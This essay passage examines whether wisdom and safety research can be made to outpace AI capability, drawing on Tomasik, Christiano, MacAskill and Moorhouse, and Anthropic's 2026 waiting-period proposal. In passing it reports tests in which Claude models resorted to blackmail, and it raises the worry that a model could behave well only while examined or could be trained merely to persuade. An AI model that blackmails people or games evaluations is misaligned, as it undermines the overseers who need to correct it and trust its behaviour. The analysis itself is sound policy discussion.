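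That objection shows that second-guessing cannot settle a question by itself, but not that early warnings never work. Whether they work depends on how people have reacted to them. Grand also argued that nobody can find out what an imagination requires without trying to build one. Tomasik replied that existing technical work already gave philosophers plenty to discuss. This answers the claim that the public needs provoking, but not the claim that builders learn things philosophers can't. In the tests on Claude described earlier, researchers did need a capable system to learn how it would misbehave.

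### When more wisdom leaves someone worse off

Tomasik offered two counterexamples to his own claim. In one, only two Stone Age tribes inhabit the Earth. One wants to leave nature untouched, and the other wants to develop it. If neither tribe ever learns more, the land stays undeveloped, as the first tribe wants. If both grow wiser, both have more means, but development becomes possible, so the first tribe is worse off even if it gained more wisdom than its rival.

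He replied that without wisdom the second tribe might start a war and ruin everything the first tribe values. Wiser tribes could agree on modest development with safeguards for nature, which might leave both better off.

Tomasik's reply works only if the power to develop is coming anyway, as the numbers from his other example show. Suppose untouched land is worth 100 to the first tribe, which gets that full value in a permanent Stone Age. Once both tribes know how to develop the land, an evenly matched fight is worth 50 to the first tribe and a good compromise might be worth 60, so even the compromise leaves it worse off than ignorance did. Tomasik assumed that AI was coming anyway, so the reply suits the case he cared about most. It is weaker for education or forecasting, which by his own account also speed up technology.

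Some disputes are easier to settle because the parties don't need the same territory. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* describes environmentalists who keep the Earth while utilitarians spread joy to distant galaxies. The two tribes can't separate in this way because they have only one planet.

Tomasik had already given a more general account in *Expected Value of Shared Information for Competing Agents* (2013). For a single agent choosing between two actions, the expected value of new information is the chance that it makes the agent switch, multiplied by how much better the new action then looks. This value is ordinarily not negative, because the agent can always stick with its original action. When a second agent learns the same thing, the value to the first agent also depends on the second agent's switches, which may make things worse by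 the first agent's values.

Suppose two agents back opposite policies, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of switching.

- There is a 9 percent chance that only the first agent switches, which is good by its own values.
- There is a 9 percent chance that only the second switches. It now backs the first agent's policy, which is also good for the first.
- There is a 1 percent chance that both switch and go on opposing each other. The first agent gains from its own switch and loses from the other's.

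Sharing information looks attractive here. But if the two agents had started out in agreement and only the second changed its position, the first would lose an ally. A suffering reducer therefore has most reason to be wary of informing people who support the same policy for different reasons. Tomasik noted that suffering reducers and utilitarians who put more weight on happiness both tend to want to end factory farming, but may disagree about human extinction.

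His other counterexample, disaster shelters, does not require anyone to switch. Shelters would help humanity rebuild after a near-extinction. Many altruists want them so that people can eventually colonize space, and Tomasik probably opposed them for the same reason. Suppose the work done on shelters is proportional to the number of supporters minus the number of opponents. If education raises the numbers from 10 supporters and 1 opponent to 1,000 and 100, the difference grows from 9 to 900. The opponents still make up one eleventh of the total, but a hundred times as much work goes into the project they dislike.

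Multiplying both sides of an election by 100 would not change the result. The claim that wisdom is positive-sum likewise depends on treating power as a share of the total. But absolute numbers matter when people build things, and any project that a majority supports and a minority opposes will grow in the same way as the shelters. Tomasik called shelters a clear exception and hoped there weren't too many others. His arithmetic gives little reason for that hope, although it exaggerates the effect if the thousandth person working on shelters adds much less than the tenth.

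Compensation could in principle make up for some of these losses. Tomasik imagined a study that agent B could carry out. The results would be worth $1,000 to B and $10,000 to agent A, but A would then use them in ways that cost B $3,000. Without compensation, B would lose $2,000 by doing the study. If A pays B $6,000 for the results, each ends up $4,000 ahead. No payment can leave both better off if A gains $3,000 and B loses $10,000, and a teacher can't charge every future shelter-builder for the damage to other people's values. Tomasik hoped instead that people who benefited would feel inclined to return the favour. For this reason, and because publishing brings feedback and reputation, he recommended sharing research by default.

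### How Tomasik's views have shifted

Tomasik changed his mind about a related question while he was still revising the essay, though the essay carries no retraction. In July 2015 he added a note to the companion essay on catastrophes, saying that he no longer supported efforts to reduce existential risks other than those from AI. He had come to think that some disasters, such as a malicious use of biotechnology, had a real chance of killing everyone, relative to their chance of only causing chaos and conflict. He treated AI differently because he thought most AIs that wiped out humanity would themselves colonize space and spread suffering.

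This greatly widens the exception for shelters. In his note, Tomasik withdraws support even from the vaccines and sensors that Bostrom recommended, to the extent that they are meant to prevent extinction. Applying the principle to reduce suffering can therefore lead to the opposite recommendation from applying it to reduce risk.

His confidence on several other questions also fell. Pablo Stafforini's *My beliefs* reproduces the probabilities Tomasik gave in 2015, and Tomasik's *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions* gives a newer set, from 2016 or later.

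| Proposition about the far future | 2015 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Faster technological innovation increases net suffering | 55% | 50% |
| The effective altruism movement reduces suffering | 60% | 50% |
| General AI under human control would mean less suffering than uncontrolled AI | 65% | 52% |

"Net suffering" means suffering caused minus suffering prevented, and ignores happiness. Tomasik described most of the numbers as quick intuitive guesses, and the 2015 version of the last question was about what he would believe after ten more years of thought. The small differences may therefore mean little, but all three estimates moved towards 50 percent. He also put the chance that MIRI reduces net suffering at only 53 percent, although he had called its work plausibly among the most effective in his essay.

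The figure for effective altruism weakens the positive-sum claim most, because expanding the movement was one of Tomasik's own proposals. He explained that many effective altruists want to fill the cosmos with sentient beings, which would create astronomical amounts of suffering along with happiness. Stafforini, who gave Tomasik's moral view a probability of 1 percent, expected the movement to cause more suffering but even more happiness, which would be a success by Stafforini's values but a failure by Tomasik's.

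Sotala and Gloor (2017), researchers at Tomasik's institute, also discussed risks of extreme suffering that a superintelligence might prevent as well as ones it might cause.

The case for wisdom before technology holds even if the odds on innovation are even, because someone with no opinion about whether technology should go faster can still want people to be wiser when it arrives. But Tomasik's lists contain no estimate for wisdom itself, and his reduced confidence about effective altruism suggests that he would have struggled to give one.

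## Whether order matters more than speed, and whether it can be steered

Many people would reject Tomasik's worries about faster technology. They think technological, economic and social progress have greatly improved people's lives, so faster progress of almost any kind should be very valuable. In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted this argument for anyone concerned with the next 100 years, and perhaps the next 500, but denied that it holds over the whole future. He considered differential intellectual progress an order of magnitude more important than intellectual progress in general.

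### Why speed may matter little in the long run

Christiano's argument starts from the fact that growth has to end. He cited Robin Hanson's calculation that if growth continued at 1 percent of its current rate for 1 percent of the sun's remaining lifetime, each atom in the galaxy would have to be about 10¹⁴⁰ times as valuable as the whole of modern society. Progress must therefore slow almost to a stop long before human history is over, and most future people will live in what Christiano called a "saturated" world. Faster progress now makes that world arrive sooner but doesn't improve it. If somebody had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, people would have enjoyed the following century much more, but the same events would have happened 100 years early.

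Speed could still matter if it left humanity better equipped for its dangers, but Christiano thought that people create almost all the problems that could permanently change human affairs. Faster progress therefore brings both defences and weapons sooner, at almost the same rate. The outcome then depends on how fast people solve problems relative to how fast they create them. Past improvements in living standards are poor evidence about that ratio, because living standards can rise while dangers grow faster than defences.

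He didn't derive the order of magnitude, so it is best read as a judgement. One reader objected that reaching a wonderful saturated world a year early means an extra year of it. The reply was that a year's delay loses only a tiny fraction of the resources humanity could ever reach, so small changes in the chance of having a long future matter more.

Another commenter objected that asteroids, supervolcanoes and hostile aliens would arrive on dates unrelated to human progress, and that a more advanced society would have a better chance of surviving them. Christiano put the risk from such outside events below 0.01 percent a year. The commenter answered that even 0.01 percent is not small if progress continues for another 1,000 years, since it adds up to about 10 percent (more exactly, 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5 percent).

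Christiano replied that the length of the period doesn't affect the value of speeding up. Suppose humanity faces a 0.01 percent risk each year until it is advanced enough to be safe. Gaining one year of progress shortens the dangerous period by a year, which removes about 0.01 percentage points of risk whether the period lasts 50 years or 1,000. The 10 percent is the total risk over the millennium, and removing all of it would require skipping the whole millennium. He added that anyone worried about asteroids should prepare for asteroids. Cutting the coming year's natural risk by 1 percent would be worth about as much as making all progress 1 percent faster for that year, and it should be far cheaper because the world spends so little on reducing natural risks.

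The commenter largely accepted the arithmetic but still objected that people know how to speed up progress, whereas the commenter knew of no marginal attempt to change its direction that had worked. The commenter also doubted that anyone could reliably tell which direction was better. Christiano answered that research on institutions, human cognition and decision-making had succeeded before. When the commenter asked what anyone could have done in 1800 or 1900, another participant suggested international cooperation and better legal systems, but conceded that easy, concrete steps are hard to name because people tend to have taken them already.

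Christiano's argument does not answer this objection. If direction matters ten times as much as speed, but the same effort changes speed twenty times as much as direction, the effort is better spent on speed. The difficulties Tomasik describes with education and forecasting also support the commenter's doubt about telling good directions from bad.

### Wisdom per unit of growth

Christiano assumed that faster growth brings problems and solutions forward together. Tomasik asked whether that is true of wisdom. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he listed several benefits of a richer world, including more trade between countries, more democracy, and more time for reflection, and noted that these seem to depend on how much a society produces, not on how fast its output is growing. Nearly everyone agrees that a richer world will be more reflective, but there is disagreement about whether the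 world will be wiser at a given level of GDP if it gets there slowly.

Tomasik suspected that it might. Crystals that grow slowly have fewer defects, and people with more time to adjust to one level of technology may improve their institutions before reaching the next. He also imagined medieval people advancing rapidly to the verge of general AI. Their beliefs and politics would have improved quickly too, but he thought they would have lacked the wisdom that the actual world gained over the centuries. This example assumes that wisdom needs centuries, so it illustrates his view more than it supports it.

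There are also reasons to prefer faster growth. Conditions are fairly good now and could get worse during a long wait, for example through a cold war between the United States and China. A friend told Tomasik that the investor Peter Thiel believes growth encourages cooperation, because in a stagnant economy one person's gain is more often another's loss. Carl Shulman pointed out that AI progress may be only loosely tied to economic growth. If slower growth led to wars that set off an arms race, it could bring AI sooner.

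The answer also depends on what triggers AI. Tomasik first supposed that AI arrives when the world reaches a certain level of GDP. A faster economy then gets there sooner, and what matters is how much wisdom it gains on the way. He then supposed that AI arrives once the world's cumulative output reaches a certain amount, whether or not the economy is growing. An economy stuck at 10 units a year will still have produced 1,000 units after a century. If wisdom stagnates whenever the economy does (which Tomasik called obviously unrealistic), that society gets AI without having become any wiser, and growth would have been better. He found the overall effect of growth unclear. He also doubted that promoting growth would usually be the best use of anyone's effort, because strong economic and political pressures already promote it.

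A toy example with illustrative numbers shows why the assumption about wisdom matters so much. Capability and wisdom both start at zero, AI arrives when capability reaches 100, and people need 60 points of wisdom to handle it well. AI arrives after 20 years if capability grows by 5 points a year, and after 40 years if it grows by 2.5. The table gives people's wisdom when AI arrives.

| How wisdom grows | Fast capability growth | Slow capability growth |
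|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 40 | 80 |
| 0.4 points for each point of capability | 40 | 40 |
| 1 point a year, plus 0.2 for each point of capability | 40 | 60 |

If wisdom grows with time alone, slowing down turns failure into success. If it grows only with capability, because people learn solely from using new technology, slowing down achieves nothing. People would instead have to raise the ratio from 0.4 to at least 0.6, for example by putting more researchers on safety. In the mixed case, slowing down is just enough. Delay therefore makes sense only if at least some of the necessary learning takes calendar time. Raising the ratio helps in all three cases, provided someone knows how to do it.

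### When AI produces the ideas

AI could change the ratio without anyone choosing to, because it will not speed up every kind of thinking equally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If every historical process sped up by the same factor, they write, the same events would just happen faster, which is Christiano's point about 1800 and 1900. But human thought and political institutions are hard to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this uneven acceleration to living through the technological changes of 1925 to 2025 with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

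Institutions can be slow even in an emergency. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on authorizing the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice may have been one reason for the delay. They claim that people would struggle to make good decisions during very fast progress and should prepare beforehand, but they don't claim that such progress would be worse overall than the ordinary kind.

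They expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology most, because researchers can advance these fields by reasoning or simulation. They expect less speedup in particle physics and drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. By that standard, AI should speed up philosophy too, since it doesn't depend on such experiments.

Philosophy's prospects look much worse if tasks are divided by how easily their answers can be verified. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents try open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This result covers only the models tested, and they plan to repeat the test with newer ones. But if easy checking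 drives AI's progress, philosophy is among the worst placed subjects, because philosophers don't agree on how to recognize a correct answer.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, has long worried that AI will speed up technology more than philosophy, the reverse of differential intellectual progress. People would then have enormous power and be as confused as before about what to do with it. Developers can train a model to write programs by rewarding programs that run correctly. But if they rewarded philosophical arguments that people find convincing, they might get a model that is merely good at convincing people.

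The problem can appear even where checking is easy, as in mathematics. AI can now solve major open problems in many mathematical fields. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration published by Tao (2026). They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of progress in understanding because it almost always required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. The signatories feared that mass-producing true-or-false results could "destroy fertile ground".

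Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed in a reply published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen accepted that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. It may take a whole community to interpret what an AI produces, and Nguyen did not think that was necessarily a flaw. He may well be right about mathematics, where people can take their time to understand a theorem, but his reply is less reassuring about AI safety, where they may have to act on a result before they have absorbed it.

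AI research is among the areas speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It is harder to say whether safety research gains as much. Anthropic has said that a capable, well-aligned model might discover new ways to keep its successors safe, or that small flaws might compound from one generation to the next, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*. Anthropic called this the part of the future it is least certain about.

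The hopeful response is to use AI deliberately for the kinds of thinking that would otherwise fall behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building AI tools for forming accurate beliefs, making deals and advising decision-makers, and having them in wide use by the time an intelligence explosion is under way. They think leaving all this to a future superintelligence would be a mistake, because some decisions will come before it exists. In 2024 the research group AI Impacts held an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, inviting people to work out what such tools would need.

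Forecasting is the most promising of these uses, because developers can eventually check forecasts against events and train on the results. Safety research is a mixed case. Anthropic's models did much of the work of finding more than 18,000 security problems in the company's own systems. Engineers can confirm that a security problem is real, but it is much harder to confirm whether a new training method has given a model good values. So AI tools may help least with the questions that Muehlhauser and Salamon most wanted answered first.

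Kapoor and colleagues are less worried about speed, because they expect the pace of human and organizational change to limit how quickly AI transforms society. That would give people more time to respond to AI in medicine or law, where new methods have to pass through hospitals, courts and regulators. It would offer less protection against a company using AI to improve its own AI, which requires far less cooperation from outsiders. Kapoor and colleagues also want resilience to be central to managing AI risks. Stronger defences would partly answer Christiano's commenter, since many of them are useful whichever way technology develops.

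### A waiting period as a test of steering

In late 2026 one of the leading AI companies tried to change the order of progress. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must slow their improvement of capability so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently or deceive people to any great extent, so studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models teach researchers a great deal, and he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

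In terms of the toy example, Amodei claims that the wisdom gained per year depends on how much capability already exists. Slowing down too early therefore wastes time, though waiting too long leaves no time at all. The tests that found blackmail in Claude models support his point about slowing down too early.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law for companies at the frontier. The most novel part is a waiting period during which companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors' capabilities. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the details. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment.

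Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that safety and security researchers can still use the new model during those 14 days. The rule directly applies differential intellectual progress, because protective work gets each new tool first. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and is moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment. This shows that at least one company can redirect its research. It is less clear whether the change is large enough and whether it will last once competitors respond.

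Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, considers the voluntary 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the point at which nobody can stop it, and that all progress halts during each wait. The waits would then add up to 6 × 14 = 84 days, far short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would give 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower end of Amodei's range.

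Even 84 days overstates the delay, because researchers keep working during the wait. If AI help roughly doubles the pace of progress, as METR's finding suggests, losing all of that help for 14 days would set progress back by about 7 days, or 42 days over six generations. Anthropic would lose less, since it could keep using its older models. The wait would matter more if each new model were a much better researcher than the last, the situation it is meant for. Amodei says that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay.

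Parekh also proposes capability thresholds, which could do more than the delay. They would block the training or deployment of models unless safety and security had improved to match. In the toy example, a delay helps only if wisdom grows with time, whereas a threshold would enforce the ratio directly. The difficulty is measuring safety, because regulators would need a test that companies could not pass with a model that merely behaves well while people are examining it.

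Competition explains why the voluntary wait is so short. According to Parekh's summary, Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Anthropic alone waited 90 days for every model, less careful developers might overtake it, which is the problem Tomasik saw in one-sided caution. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Häggström rejects this reasoning, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

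Amodei also believes that a successful company can pull others towards better practices, which he calls a race to the top. New recruits tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this a cool dynamic but doubts that it outweighs the drawbacks. Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and its presence there encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. So the strategy speeds up both safety and capability, and it is hard to tell whether it improves their ratio.

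A law could bind all the American companies at once. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits on the day Amodei published his plan (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). But David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). When Amodei made his first appeal in September, neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act, according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026).

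Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the companies for a different reason. He agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race while its chief executive was proposing how to slow it, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He does not think the direction of technology is fixed, because new technologies develop where there is money to be made and regulation can change which uses are profitable. That is a more specific answer to Christiano's commenter than a general hope for wiser institutions, but it depends on a government willing to regulate.
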